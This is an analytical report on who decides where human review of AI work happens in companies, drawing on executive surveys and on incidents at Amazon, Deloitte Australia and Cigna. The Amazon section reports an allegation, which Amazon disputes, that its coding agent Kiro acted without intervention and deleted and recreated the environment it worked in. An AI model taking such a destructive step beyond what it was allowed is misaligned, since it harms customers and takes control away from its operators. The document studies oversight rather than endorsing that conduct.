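Surveys cover many more companies than the logs do, since most of the logs came from one coding product and one software firm. But surveys record what executives say about company policy, and an executive who describes a review rule may not know whether staff follow it. Most sponsors also have something to sell. IBM sells AI systems and software for governing them, Zapier sells a tool that pauses AI workflows for approval, and McKinsey and PwC advise companies on AI. The sponsors therefore have a reason to look for problems that customers would pay to fix, though that doesn't make their figures wrong.

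### How much review executives report

In July 2026, Zapier had the polling firm Centiment survey 518 directors, vice presidents and top executives at US companies with at least 100 employees (Gillespie, 2026, *45% of execs limit human AI oversight to high-stakes work*). In 26% of companies, people approve every AI action they can feasibly review, and in another 29% they approve most actions. In 30%, the AI works alone on most tasks and people step in only for high-stakes actions. The remaining 15% run AI with no human approval.

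The 45% in the headline combines the last two groups, but a retailer that reviews only large refunds has little in common with one that reviews nothing. Under the cost rule, it is often best to review only the cases with the most at stake. The headline could equally have combined the first two groups and reported that 55% of companies approve most or all of what their AI does. The survey also left out companies without a formal AI policy, which probably review less.

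Gillespie also reports that when these companies decide which actions need approval, 66% consider regulation, 52% consider whether the action can be undone, and 49% consider its dollar value or business impact. About half therefore don't consider reversibility, although it is in theory one of the strongest reasons to place a checkpoint before an action rather than after it.

Executives' preferences depend only loosely on the stakes. Most would let AI act without telling them first, whether to update a customer record (79%) or to approve a budget item of up to $1,000 (60%). Gillespie concludes that most executives want a person involved once AI affects the budget, but the 60% figure suggests otherwise, at least for small sums.

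Thirty-eight percent of the executives said their company had suffered harm, such as lost revenue or time spent redoing work, after using AI without human review. Only 15% of companies run AI with no human approval, so at least 23% were harmed but now have some human approval. These companies either added review afterwards or had review rules that didn't cover the harmful actions.

Among executives whose companies had problems with AI, 49% think their workplace has too much oversight of it, compared with 9% at other companies. Gillespie suggests that overloaded reviewers may be approving work they haven't checked, or that companies that watch AI closely notice more errors. Executives may also find oversight excessive because their companies added approvals after a mistake. A single survey can't separate these explanations. Gillespie also states that companies that require approval for every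 feasible action get no better output than those that review only high-stakes work, but offers no comparison of the two groups' results.

A company can also require approval from people who cannot judge what they approve. HFS Research's *Humans at the Helm of AI*, produced with the technology services company Altimetrik, covers 505 senior executives at very large companies. Of these, 53% rely mainly on human review to govern AI, but only 18% can question the reasoning behind what they approve. If both figures are shares of all the companies, at least 35% rely mainly on human review but cannot question that reasoning.

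Explanations of an AI agent's decisions may matter less to reviewers than they seem to. A clerk can check a refund against the order and the photograph without knowing how the agent reached its decision, and in experiments, explanations did not reliably improve reviewers' results. It would be more useful to know how many reviewers can see the original evidence.

PwC's *Human oversight* describes a similar gap. While 92% of IT leaders are highly confident that they can override AI outputs, only 23% are completely confident that their workforce understands AI's limitations. "Completely" is a stricter test than "highly", which explains some of the difference. Still, the ability to override outputs is of little use if employees don't recognise the errors.

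Middle Eastern chief executives expect people to review less in future. In an IBM survey summarised in Channel Post MEA's *IBM Study Reveals Middle East CEOs Are Redesigning Leadership Teams*, they estimated that AI already makes 25% of rule-based operational decisions without human intervention. They expect that share to reach 48% by 2030.

### Who answers for AI

*AI agents are testing corporate governance* (Gibson, 2026) reports on IBM's survey of more than 3,200 senior executives in eight countries in Europe and the Middle East. Almost all of the executives (98%) said their organisation had formally assigned responsibility for AI risk at board level, and 26% said it had a board committee dedicated to AI. They agreed much less on who is responsible when an agent causes harm. Only 17% chose the most common answer, the chief information officer or chief technology officer.

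The other 83% of companies may also have someone accountable. If ten companies each named a different executive, no role would get more than 10% of the answers, even though every company had a clear answer. To detect confusion within a company, IBM would have to ask several people there and compare their answers.

HFS Research found that the chief executive has day-to-day accountability for AI in 6% of organisations but takes part in 20% of the conversations after an incident. It treats this as a failure of ownership, but a chief executive would probably also join the discussion after a serious warehouse fire without managing fire safety every day. Based on these figures, though, some chief executives do seem to become involved only after others have made the important choices about review. If the retailer's chief executive first hears about the $200 refund limit after a run of wrong payments,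 it is too late to prevent them.

In IBM's European and Middle Eastern survey, eight in ten executives said that an AI incident had reached their board or top executives within the past year. Only 40% of those organisations, or about 32% of all those surveyed, reported changing their AI governance policy or framework in response. The others may have repaired the agent or retrained staff without changing the policy. Companies may also differ on whether a change such as lowering a refund limit from $200 to $100 counts as governance or routine maintenance.

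McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026) surveyed about 500 organisations between December 2025 and January 2026, and about 8% reported an AI-related incident, a tenth of IBM's share. IBM defined incidents broadly, including agent failures, data exposure, wrong AI decisions and security breaches. The two surveys also covered different regions and periods. McKinsey's respondents included people responsible for AI governance, who may have been reluctant to report failures in their own work. Because the two figures differ so much, neither is a reliable estimate of how often AI goes wrong.

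Technology, information security and compliance departments are mainly responsible for AI governance, according to McKinsey trust survey results published in Stanford University's AI Index and summarised by the bank MUFG (2026). These departments sit between the board and the project team. They may be better placed than a board to see many projects at once, but they can also have little direct contact with the refund claims.

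McKinsey found that organisations with a clear owner for responsible AI averaged 2.6 on a four-level maturity scale, while those without an accountable function averaged 1.8. Some of this difference may come from the measure itself, because governance is one of the five areas McKinsey scores. Spending could also explain some of it. Organisations that invested at least $25 million in responsible AI scored much higher, and a company with that budget can pay for both a senior owner and better controls.

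### Chief AI officers and what they control

IBM (2026) reported in May that 76% of the organisations in its survey of chief executives had a chief AI officer, up from 26% a year earlier. Some of these officers may be existing executives who received a new title, so the increase doesn't show how many companies changed who makes decisions.

From April to June, IBM (2026) worked with Oxford Economics to survey 1,667 executives responsible for AI. IBM calls all of them chief AI officers, although some are heads of AI or chief data officers. Only 18% said they had full control over AI investment decisions. EconoTimes' *IBM Survey Finds Few AI Executives Control Investment Decisions* (2026) reports that 15% of them had full authority over AI workforce strategy.

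These low figures are unsurprising, since few executives below the chief executive have full control over any large expense. They are also weak evidence of who has authority over human review. A chief AI officer who needs the finance director's agreement to buy a model might still be able to stop the refund agent from launching, and one who controls the whole AI budget might leave every review limit to the teams.

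Of the AI leaders IBM surveyed, 73% had defined where human oversight is non-negotiable, but only 61% said that decision rights over AI were clear and consistently applied. So between 12% and 39% required oversight somewhere without clear and consistent rules about who decides, depending on how far the two groups overlap.

IBM (2026) reported in June that two-thirds of 2,000 technology executives were accountable for AI systems they did not fully control, an example of the gap between formal and real authority. IBM's European and Middle Eastern respondents most often named chief information and technology officers as responsible for harms caused by agents. If the same pattern holds in both samples, many of the executives who would have to explain a refund agent's mistakes could not have changed its review limit by themselves.

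Leaders are also often vague about when to stop a project. Only 31% of the AI leaders IBM surveyed thought clear thresholds for stopping AI initiatives were critical to success. Forty per cent said their organisation discussed the decision but delayed acting when performance figures showed a chance to improve results. A retailer with no stopping threshold could keep discussing its refund agent's losses for months while the agent continued to pay claims.

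### What the successful companies have in common

Several survey sponsors compare organisations that do well with AI against the rest, and the differences are often large. AI leaders in IBM's "high-impact" group report that 63% of their projects deliver measurable results, compared with 43% for the others.

PwC Japan's *生成AIに関する実態調査2026 春 6カ国比較* (2026) covers generative AI in six countries, but the comparison below uses only the Japanese sample. The respondents were managers at organisations with annual revenue of at least ¥50 billion. PwC compared 83 people who said results had greatly exceeded expectations with 177 who said they had fallen short.

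| Survey | What respondents reported | More successful group | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | AI outputs can trigger actions autonomously | 96% | 40% |
| IBM | Company stops or cuts failing projects even if they have a senior sponsor | 96% | 46% |
| PwC | The company president leads AI adoption directly | 39% | 9% |
| PwC | The IT department leads AI adoption | 29% | 48% |
| PwC | The company has a chief AI officer | 57% | 7% |
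| PwC | AI is a formal part of the department's work process | 81% | 14% |

Corporate planning departments led adoption equally often in PwC's two groups (30%), so the groups differ mainly in how often presidents or IT departments led it. Job titles explain part of the difference in chief AI officers. In the successful group, 70% have a chief AI officer or an executive who does the same job under another title, compared with 26% in the other group.

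IBM's successful group is nearly four times as likely as the others to say it can quickly pause, adjust or redirect AI without disrupting operations. Together with the first row of the table, this suggests a move from approving each action to watching the system and intervening, as experienced Claude Code users do. But in one of PwC's interviews, staff at the insurance group MS&AD credit successful uses, such as answering internal enquiries, partly to having a person make the final check. They believe this made colleagues more willing to accept the AI.

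McKinsey's main AI survey had the most direct question about a decision to use human review. Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,719 people in 97 countries in May and June for *The state of AI in 2026*. They classed 92 respondents as high performers, meaning that they attributed at least 5% of operating profit to AI and described its value as significant. High performers were more likely than the 1,429 others in the comparison to say that their organisation had "determined how and when model outputs need a human in the loop". CX Today's *McKinsey's State Of AI* describes a difference in the same direction in the 2025 survey.

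With only 92 high performers, a result for that group could be off by about ten percentage points from sampling error alone. Although PwC's successful group is slightly smaller, its largest differences are unlikely to be due to chance. It is harder to determine what caused them.

In most business functions, McKinsey's high performers report scaling agents at over three times the rate of other respondents. A company with many agents needs rules about human review, while one that uses AI only to summarise meetings may not have written any yet. Companies can also appoint a chief AI officer because AI has become important to the business. In both cases, governance would follow success or heavy use of AI rather than cause it.

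Each respondent also judged the results and described the organisation, so optimism about AI could have made them generous about both the company's results and its leadership. In PwC's successful group, 66% expected AI to replace at least 60% of their company's work, compared with 11% in the other group. "Greatly exceeded expectations" also depends on what the respondent expected, so a respondent who expected very little could place their company in the successful group after a modest gain.

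McKinsey could run a better test with data it already has, because 552 of its 2026 respondents also completed the 2025 survey. Tinkoff and colleagues used their answers to check findings about employment, but could also check whether companies that had set rules for human review in 2025 did better a year later. If 6% of these respondents were high performers, as in the full sample, there would be only about 33 of them. The result would be imprecise, but the test would measure the rules before the outcome.

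Even a causal result would leave much of the question of where to place human review unanswered. A company that reviews every output and one that has decided almost no outputs need human review can both answer yes to McKinsey's question. None of the comparisons measures how often reviewers catch errors, so higher profits could come from good review or from a useful AI system whose errors nobody has counted.

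### No direct question about who places the checkpoints

None of the survey questions described here covers which level of a company decides where to place human review. The closest question, about responsibility for AI governance, comes from another Zapier survey, which Centiment conducted in May 2026 among 548 executives at US companies with at least 500 employees. *79% of company execs say employees work around their AI governance policies* (Kutch, 2026) reports that 51% of the companies have one dedicated team responsible for AI governance, while in 41% responsibility varies by department or business unit.

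The 51% and 41% don't measure how many companies decide centrally and how many decide locally, because "responsible for AI governance" can describe different arrangements. A dedicated team might write a general policy and let each project choose its own checkpoints, or it might insist on approving the $200 refund limit. Where responsibility varies by department, a department head might decide without consulting the project team.

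Responsibility after a failure is just as mixed. Executives in the same survey, who could give more than one answer, said that blame typically falls on a central AI team (57%), the people operating the workflow (51%) and the person who built or configured it (46%). Nearly one in four said that teams share accountability but assign it inconsistently.

Gillespie's finding that 62% of companies vary their approval policy by department or function also doesn't show who sets the policy. Executives may have set a stricter rule for finance, or the finance department may have written its own. PwC's question about who leads adoption doesn't show this either, because a president who pushes every division to use AI may never look at a review threshold. In IBM's Middle Eastern survey, 68% of executives said they were decentralising decision-making, but that covers decisions in general.

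Two interviews address where human review belongs and who decides more directly than the survey percentages do. In PwC's Japanese report, Maiko Nishiwaki, a transformation director at Japan Tobacco, argues that companies can't simply leave the handling of input data, intermediate reviews and the direction of AI's output to their HR and IT departments, but have to design it around the work of each function. Nishiwaki also warns against leaving the wider transformation to front-line teams. Nishiwaki is arguing for using local knowledge within a company-wide direction, but doesn't specify who makes the final decision.

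In PwC's *Human oversight*, the chief information security officer of a geosciences company describes collective decisions about AI use, with each function contributing its view. The officer thinks this stops any single viewpoint from dominating. It could also slow decisions, and the account does not cover what happens when the functions disagree. Accounts from two executives can illustrate how companies divide the decision, but not how common each arrangement is.

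A better survey would ask who last changed the rule that sends cases to a person in a company's largest AI application, who had to approve the change, and whether anyone had ever overruled the project team. Researchers should ask both the project manager and an executive, because any disagreement would be more informative than either answer alone. For example, a retailer's chief AI officer might claim to set the refund limit, while the project manager reports changing it twice last year without asking.

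### Delays and workarounds

The main complaint about central review is that it delays projects. In IBM's survey of AI leaders, 75% said that governance, risk or compliance delays AI-driven action. EconoTimes' *AI Governance Reviews Slow Projects as Oversight Struggles to Keep Pace* (2026) reports on a survey of 1,200 senior decision-makers by Sapio Research and OneTrust, which sells governance software. In that survey, conducted in June and July 2026, 96% said that governance requirements had slowed or complicated at least one AI initiative in the previous year.

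OneTrust's figure counts any company where governance slowed or complicated at least one AI project. If every company ran 30 AI projects in a year and each project had an independent 10% chance of being affected, 96% of companies would report at least one case, even though about 90% of projects would be unaffected. The question also groups slowing a project with complicating it, and an extra form would count as a complication.

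IBM's wording is ambiguous in a different way. A delay to "AI-driven action" could mean that a project waited for approval to launch, or that a running agent waited for someone to approve each action. The first is mostly a one-off delay, while the second grows with the number of cases. A company that wants to reduce delay needs to know which kind it has, because hiring more people to approve individual actions would not shorten the wait for a monthly committee meeting that approves launches.

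A delay can also be worth its cost. If the refund agent would save the retailer $5,000 a week, a review that postpones the launch by four weeks costs $20,000. The review is worth that if it has more than a 10% chance of preventing a $200,000 mistake. A count of delayed projects isn't enough to distinguish useful reviews from wasteful ones, because it doesn't include how long the projects waited or what the reviewers found.

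There is better evidence that delay encourages people to avoid review. In OneTrust's survey, 33% of respondents had seen staff turn to unapproved AI because the approved route took too long. EconoTimes also cites a survey of 202 senior AI executives by the accounting and consulting firm EY. Of these, 98% had formal AI governance policies, but 47% said their organisation had bypassed its own process for an urgent deployment. As with OneTrust's 96%, the 47% may include companies where this happened only once.

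Workarounds may be more frequent than that. In Kutch's survey, 52% of executives described employees bypassing governance as a widespread problem, and another 27% said it happened in specific teams. The combined share was about 81% at companies with fewer than 5,000 employees and 64% at larger ones. Kutch suspects that executives at the largest companies can see less of what staff do. Larger companies may also have better technical controls. System logs would be a more reliable way to check these explanations than another survey of executives.

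Leaders disagree about whether to deploy AI before governance is ready. Kutch reports that 47% of companies hold back deployment until governance and testing are complete, while 41% launch quickly and refine the rules later. In IBM's European and Middle Eastern survey, 56% of respondents go ahead within agreed risk limits when deployment outpaces governance, and about a third wait for governance to catch up. Agreed limits can be a reasonable compromise if software enforces them. For example, the retailer's leadership might let any team launch an agent that can pay out no more than $1,000 a week in total, and require central approval for agents with higher limits.

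Companies with strong controls can still move quickly. IBM's high-impact leaders expand successful projects across the company in an average of 8 months, compared with 13.5 months for the others, and report being better able to pause their systems. This comparison has the same weaknesses as the other comparisons of successful companies, and EconoTimes notes that the surveys don't show that governance itself speeds up deployment. Modern software, for example, might make it easier both to expand a project and to stop one.

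If a central office takes eight weeks to approve a checkpoint plan and the project team launches after two, the team has decided where the checkpoints go, even though that decision formally belongs to the office. The office is also unlikely to learn from the case, because a team that skipped approval has little reason to report its errors. The retailer could set a maximum waiting time for low-risk agents and record every launch without approval. If most of those launches came from teams that had waited longer than the maximum, the office would need more staff or fewer cases.

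## Incidents that changed who reviews AI work

A change that skips approval may do no harm for months, and executives have little reason to ask who checked it until something goes wrong. Even a serious failure does not always lead to new rules. In IBM's European and Middle Eastern survey, only 40% of the organisations where an AI incident had reached senior leadership then changed their AI governance. At Amazon, an executive stepped in after a series of outages. A client put pressure on Deloitte Australia, and a legislature acted after reports about the health insurer Cigna.

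### Amazon's retail outages

On 5 March 2026, shoppers on Amazon's retail site could not check out, see prices or open their accounts for about six hours. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that this was one of four high-severity incidents in a single week. NDTV, summarising internal documents obtained by Business Insider, puts the loss from the 5 March outage at 6.3 million orders. Amazon had already lost about 120,000 orders in an outage on 2 March that showed customers wrong delivery times.

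Amazon's engineers had always reviewed code, as The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* points out, and the company already had a formal process for documenting and approving changes to live systems. The internal documents link Amazon's AI coding assistant, Q, to the outage of 2 March, and attribute the 5 March outage to a change that went live without the approval process. The 5 March outage accounted for about 98% of the orders lost in the two. Engineers could evidently deploy changes without approval, which in practice left the decision about review with whoever made the change.

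Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible for the site's underlying technology, used the weekly retail technology meeting on 10 March to examine the outages. The Financial Times had obtained his email to staff and a briefing note for the meeting. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Proceed with caution’*, relays the newspaper's account and the company's reply. Amazon also published a rebuttal of its own. The two sides differ on several points:

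| Point | Internal documents, as the press reported them | Amazon's public account |
|---|---|---|
| AI's part in the outages | "Gen-AI assisted changes" were one factor in a trend going back to the third quarter of 2025 | Only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools, and none involved AI-written code |
| The incident that involved AI | Q contributed to the outage of 2 March | An engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki |
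| New sign-off | Junior and mid-level engineers need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes | Amazon requires no such approval |
| The meeting | A mandatory "deep dive" | A regular weekly operations meeting |

Both accounts of AI's part could be accurate. Amazon counted incidents from about one week, while the briefing note described a trend over several months. A change can also be AI-assisted even if a person wrote all the code, because the engineer may have acted on an AI tool's advice. The Financial Times saw two versions of the note and reported that someone had deleted the reference to AI before the meeting. Whoever deleted it may have been correcting a mistake or avoiding embarrassment. Amazon says the newspaper corrected some of its initial assertions, but doesn't say which ones.

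Accounts of the sign-off rule contradict each other, which some later commentary has missed. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* states as fact that Amazon introduced extra senior reviews for AI-assisted changes, although it reports other parts of the company's denial.

Business Insider's documents describe a broader measure, a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 systems that directly affect customers. Engineers changing these systems had to get two people to review their work, record the change in an internal approval tool and use an automated system that applies Amazon's central reliability rules. Treadwell called this "controlled friction". Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* reports both the reset and Amazon's denial that it added approval requirements for engineers who work with AI tools. A stricter rule for everyone who changes a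 critical system would not contradict that denial.

If the documents are accurate, an executive chose which systems needed extra review, how many reviewers each change needed and how long the rule would last. Selecting changes by system seems more practical than selecting them by whether AI helped. A rule based on AI use would require engineers to declare it, and would cover nearly every change as more of them use AI.

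Requiring senior sign-off on every AI-assisted change would also take a lot of senior engineers' time. At the mid-sized software firm that He, Agarwal and colleagues studied, active developers averaged 44 changes a month at the peak. A senior engineer who approved that many for each of four colleagues would review 177 a month. At 15 minutes each, that is about 44 hours, more than a working week.

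### Whether more reviewers would have helped

If two reviewers each catch 70% of faults and work independently, together they catch 91%. In the incident Amazon describes, however, the engineer relied on an outdated wiki. A second reviewer who checked the same page would probably have approved the same mistake, so correcting the wiki may have been more useful than adding a reviewer. Amazon says it has addressed the issue and updated its internal guidance.

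A second reviewer also cannot catch a change that skips review. Business Insider's *Millions of lost orders, website errors, and 'sharp edges'* lists bypassed authorisation requirements among the causes of the wider series of incidents. Deployment software that blocks unapproved changes would help more with these bypasses than a stricter rule that engineers can still ignore.

Amazon says that in the incident involving AI, its systems let one team's error have a broader impact than it should have. Last Week in AWS's commentary *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* similarly criticizes Amazon for having too few safeguards to stop one person's mistake from spreading. If so, Amazon could reduce the damage without improving review, for example by releasing each change to a small share of customers first. If the 5 March fault had reached only 1% of the orders it affected before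 someone noticed it, about 63,000 orders would have been lost.

Amazon had added a checkpoint after an earlier incident too. In December 2025, Cost Explorer, which AWS customers use to track their spending, went down in one region. A senior employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let an AI agent resolve an issue "without intervention". According to the newspaper's sources, the agent was Amazon's coding tool, Kiro, and it decided to delete and recreate the environment it was working in. Amazon blamed access controls that a person had misconfigured, and said the same problem could happen with any tool. It called the newspaper's claim of a second AWS outage "entirely false". It nevertheless required peer review for access to production, the live system.

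The Stack noted that Amazon had not specified who counts as a peer under that rule, or whether it covers an agent's access as well as a person's. If two junior engineers can approve each other's requests, the rule adds less protection than it appears to. In TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap*, Kyler Middleton, a software engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, argued that nobody should have that much access without peer review, with or without AI. Amazon says AWS was not involved in the March outages, so the December rule may never have applied to the retail teams.

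It is also unclear whether AI made outages more common at Amazon. The company told the press that it had seen no compelling evidence of this, but it released no data that would let anyone check, as The Register's *Amazon insists AI coding isn't source of outages* observes. An unnamed Amazon engineer told Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database*, that people rely on AI so much that "they stop reviewing the code altogether", but one engineer's impression isn't enough to answer the question either. To find out, Amazon would have to compare incidents per thousand changes with and without AI on similar systems.

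### What Amazon's leaders have said since

In June, when a 90-day rule that began in March would have expired, Eric Brandwine, a vice president in Amazon's security organisation, argued against relying on repeated human approvals. In The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing*, he says that people asked to approve one agent action after another do well at first but soon do poorly. He prefers to make whoever deploys an agent responsible for what it does. Each agent at Amazon has its own identity, so the logs record both the agent and the person it acted for. Amazon also limits each agent through task-dependent permissions and fixed bans on destructive actions.

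Treadwell's measure had more people review a change before it was made, whereas Brandwine would address the same problem by relying more on technical limits and on responsibility for the outcome. The two positions don't conflict directly, because the March reset concerned changes to code and Brandwine was talking about approving agents' actions. The evidence that responsibility improves review is weak, since telling doctors that they were fully responsible made almost no difference in Liu and Wu's experiment.

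In October, Amazon's senior engineers revised the company's description of the software engineer's job. The accompanying memo, published in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026), says that engineers are best judged by long-term outcomes. It calls counts of AI usage, code changes and reviews deeply flawed measures, although it finds that they correlate well with results for now. Judging engineers by outcomes could help review indirectly, because an engineer whose managers count completed reviews has a reason to hurry through them. But the memo also urges engineers to bring AI into their daily work as soon as possible, which will probably give reviewers more to read.

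### Deloitte Australia's report for the government

In July 2025, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published a report it had commissioned from Deloitte Australia for about A$440,000. The report examined the government's system for penalising jobseekers who don't meet their obligations. Chris Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report cited academic works that did not exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. In October, the department published a corrected version, which disclosed that Deloitte had used GPT-4o for part of the work. Deloitte agreed to repay the final instalment of its fee.

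The firm normally approves a commissioned report before delivery, and the client accepts it before publication. The false references got through both steps. Press coverage at the time did not establish who, if anyone, had checked them at either step. A partner reading for the argument, or an official reading for the recommendations, may never open the works a report cites.

The original report had about 140 references. At three minutes each, one person could have looked up all of them in seven hours, a very small part of the work that a A$440,000 fee pays for. The department could have checked a random sample of 20 in an hour. If one reference in ten was false, that sample would have had about a 90% chance of including at least one false reference.

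The department said the corrections did not affect the report's substance or recommendations, but Rudge argued that readers could not trust recommendations based on a flawed method that Deloitte had not originally disclosed. Deloitte did not say that AI had caused the errors. A false reference is easy to recognise once someone looks for it, but a weak inference from a real source is much harder to detect, and correcting the reference list would not fix it.

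In this case the client could force a change because it was paying, even though it had no authority over the firm's staff. The correction and refund dealt with one report but did not in themselves add a checkpoint to the next one. To add one, a client could require consultants to declare any use of AI and name the person who checked the references, and could withhold the final payment until its own staff had checked a sample. The client would then be deciding where review happens inside another organisation's project.

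### Cigna's one-second reviews

The Cigna case shows that a checkpoint can be in the right place, with qualified staff, and still provide almost no review. In March 2023, ProPublica reported on PxDx, a system Cigna used to process claims. The software compared the patient's diagnosis with the tests and procedures Cigna considered acceptable for it. When the two did not match, the claim went to a Cigna doctor to deny. Former Cigna doctors said they signed these denials in batches without opening the patients' files.

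According to internal company documents reported by ProPublica, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. By Lijo's formula, a 1.2-second look would find about 0.4% of the errors if finding one takes five minutes on average. Under any plausible change to that five-minute assumption, the review would still be too short to be a real check.

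Cigna had placed the doctor's sign-off immediately before the denial, where it belongs in theory. It had a legal reason for this, because many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. But the company had little financial reason to make the review thorough. An insurer pays for both the doctor's time and the claim when the doctor finds a wrong denial, but the patient gets the bill when the doctor misses it. A patient can appeal, but one of the internal documents included an estimate that only 5% would.

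Cigna called the news coverage biased and incomplete. It said PxDx was a simple tool that sped up payment for common, relatively cheap tests by automatically approving correctly coded claims. It also said the reviews took place after treatment, so a denial did not prevent anyone from receiving care. That distinction is fair, but a patient who expects to be billed may avoid the next test.

Cigna also denied that PxDx was artificial intelligence, and based on the public description, it was right. Matching two codes against a list needs no machine learning, and Cigna had used the system for over a decade. The case is still relevant to AI because the doctors were in the same position as anyone who approves a machine's output in bulk. The software's simplicity may have made the weakness easier to miss, since a company that looked only for risky AI would have had no reason to examine it.

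California's legislature responded to the wider use of software in insurance decisions with Senate Bill 1120, the Physicians Make Decisions Act. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2024, and it took effect in January 2025. Under the law, only a licensed physician, or another licensed health professional competent in the clinical issues involved, may deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Insurers may use software to help, but it must take account of the patient's own medical history and circumstances, and regulators can inspect it.

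The law applies to any "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool", so an insurer can't avoid it by arguing that its system is too simple to be AI. But its main requirement would not have prevented what ProPublica described, because doctors had signed Cigna's denials and California already required a qualified professional to make such decisions. The new law sets no minimum review time. Its requirement to consider the individual patient is more useful, because a regulator could ask for the time records and argue that nobody can consider a patient's circumstances in 1.2 seconds.

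### An executive, a client and a legislature

Amazon's leadership responded fastest, with Treadwell's meeting five days after the largest outage. Australia's department published the corrected report about three months after the original, and California's law took effect 21 months after ProPublica's article. A fast response matters when the faulty process is still running. At the rate in the documents, Cigna's doctors would have denied more than three million claims in 21 months.

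The slower routes reached further or lasted longer. California's law applies to every health insurer the state regulates, including those with no scandal, and only the legislature can repeal it. Amazon's reset, by contrast, covered only its own most important systems and had an end date, and the executive who imposed it could have lifted it early if it slowed the engineers too much. OpenAI's leaders likewise ended their September 2026 pause in training their most capable models after 11 days.

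Those who decided also knew different things. Treadwell could see which systems had failed and which changes had skipped approval, so he could choose about 335 systems for extra review. The Australian department saw a finished report, so it could judge the references but not how Deloitte's staff had worked. A legislature knows least about any single workflow. It can reasonably decide which profession must make a decision, but it would struggle to set a minimum review time for every kind of claim, so the insurer keeps most of the authority over how carefully its doctors review.

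In all three cases, outsiders or senior people became involved because they could now see the harm. Aghion and Tirole's theory helps to explain why they did not step in sooner, because an incident gives superiors information they would otherwise have to look for. Cost does not explain the timing well. The weaknesses at Cigna had probably existed for years, and the extra hour of checking would have been worth paying for before Deloitte's report as well as after it.

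### Why incidents are poor evidence about checkpoints

An incident shows that a checkpoint can fail, but calculating how often checkpoints fail also requires the total number of changes. Four outages in a week would mean a failure rate a hundred times higher if they came from 1,000 changes than if they came from 100,000. None of the public accounts of Amazon's outages includes the number of changes that passed review without trouble, or the number that skipped approval and did no harm.

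The incidents that become public are also unusual. Millions of shoppers can notice an outage, and anyone with a library catalogue can check a reference. The Cigna figures came out only because reporters obtained internal documents. Errors that reviewers catch rarely get attention. David Loker, an executive at CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, told Nolan about AI-written code that looked valid but would have taken down the company's database. The code never went live, so a company that studied only its outages would learn nothing from it about which reviews work.

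A fall in incidents after a new rule is weak evidence that the rule works. Suppose a company averages two serious outages a quarter, occurring at random, and adds a second reviewer after a quarter with six. Even if the second reviewer prevents no outages, the next quarter has a 98% chance of having fewer than six. Leaders who act after an unusually bad period will nearly always see an improvement.

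A better comparison would use the long-run average, but a single quarter has too few outages to show much. If the new rule halved the rate, the company would have a 74% chance of seeing at most one outage in the next quarter. If the rule had no effect, the chance would still be 41%. A drop in outages could also have other causes. Amazon's reset combined extra reviewers, more documentation and automated checks, and the extra work may have led engineers to make fewer changes, which would reduce outages even if the reviews were no better.

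A company could learn more by applying the new rule to a random half of its critical systems and comparing outages per thousand changes in the two halves. After a serious incident, executives may find it hard to defend leaving half the systems unchanged. They could instead plant harmless faults in proposed changes and compare how many one reviewer finds with how many two find, without waiting for the next outage.

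## Company-wide bodies that take the decision out of the project

If the leaked documents are right, Amazon picked its 335 systems for extra review only after outages caused it to lose millions of orders. Other companies have procedures that send certain projects to a central body before launch, whether or not anything has gone wrong. These procedures differ mainly in what triggers a referral and whether the body can stop the project.

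### Referral by type of use at Microsoft and IBM

Microsoft refers projects to a central office based on how the system will be used. Its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, a submission to an international reporting scheme, defines "sensitive uses" as those that could significantly affect individuals or society, for example people's life opportunities, physical safety or human rights. A team with such a project must notify the Office of Responsible AI, which also writes the definitions, and go through extra governance steps. The retailer's refund agent might not count as a sensitive use, but an agent that screens applicants for warehouse jobs would.

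New features as well as new products can trigger the process. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* describes a team that took capabilities such as memory through a Sensitive Use review. Another edition of the report describes a central oversight process that verifies that teams have dealt with the risks before release. SecurityBrief, a trade publication, reports that some of Microsoft's toughest measures now apply to systems with significant cyber-related uses.

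Reviewers can attach conditions to a project, and Microsoft can also refuse it. Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech* reports that the company claims to have declined to build and deploy certain AI applications. In 2019 its president, Brad Smith, said it had refused to supply facial recognition for a Californian law enforcement agency's cars and body cameras. By 2024, Smith and the chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, led a Responsible AI Council above the office, so disputed cases could reach top executives.

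Microsoft's 2024 transparency report counted more than 900 submissions for sensitive-use review since 2019, including about 300 in 2023, or roughly six a week. So teams do use the process, but the count doesn't measure how often the office changed or stopped a project, or how many sensitive projects were never submitted. Company documents on AI governance usually describe how a process should work and seldom report its results.

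IBM relies less on the project team to recognise a risky project. Its business units have "focal points", staff trained in AI ethics who assess proposed uses, handle the simpler ones and forward others to a company-wide AI Ethics Board. The board's members come from across the company, and its co-chairs have included the chief privacy officer and the global leader for AI ethics. It takes part in decisions about products and services as well as policy. A committee of senior executives oversees the board, so disputes the board can't settle presumably go to that committee. IBM has published much more about this structure than about how many projects the board has blocked.

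A focal point is a sensible answer to the problem in Garicano's model that workers must recognise an exception before they can refer it. However, a focal point whose manager wants the product launched may hesitate to refer an exception. IBM could reduce that pressure by having the board, rather than the business unit, judge the focal point's performance.

### OpenAI's reviews between stages

At OpenAI, the stage a model has reached triggers review. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, covers its most capable models from training to release. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before employees can use the model outside the research environment, and another before outside users get it. The table follows the description in 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026).

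| Stage | What the model can reach | Safeguards OpenAI mainly relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Isolated computers without live internet access | Isolation and monitoring |
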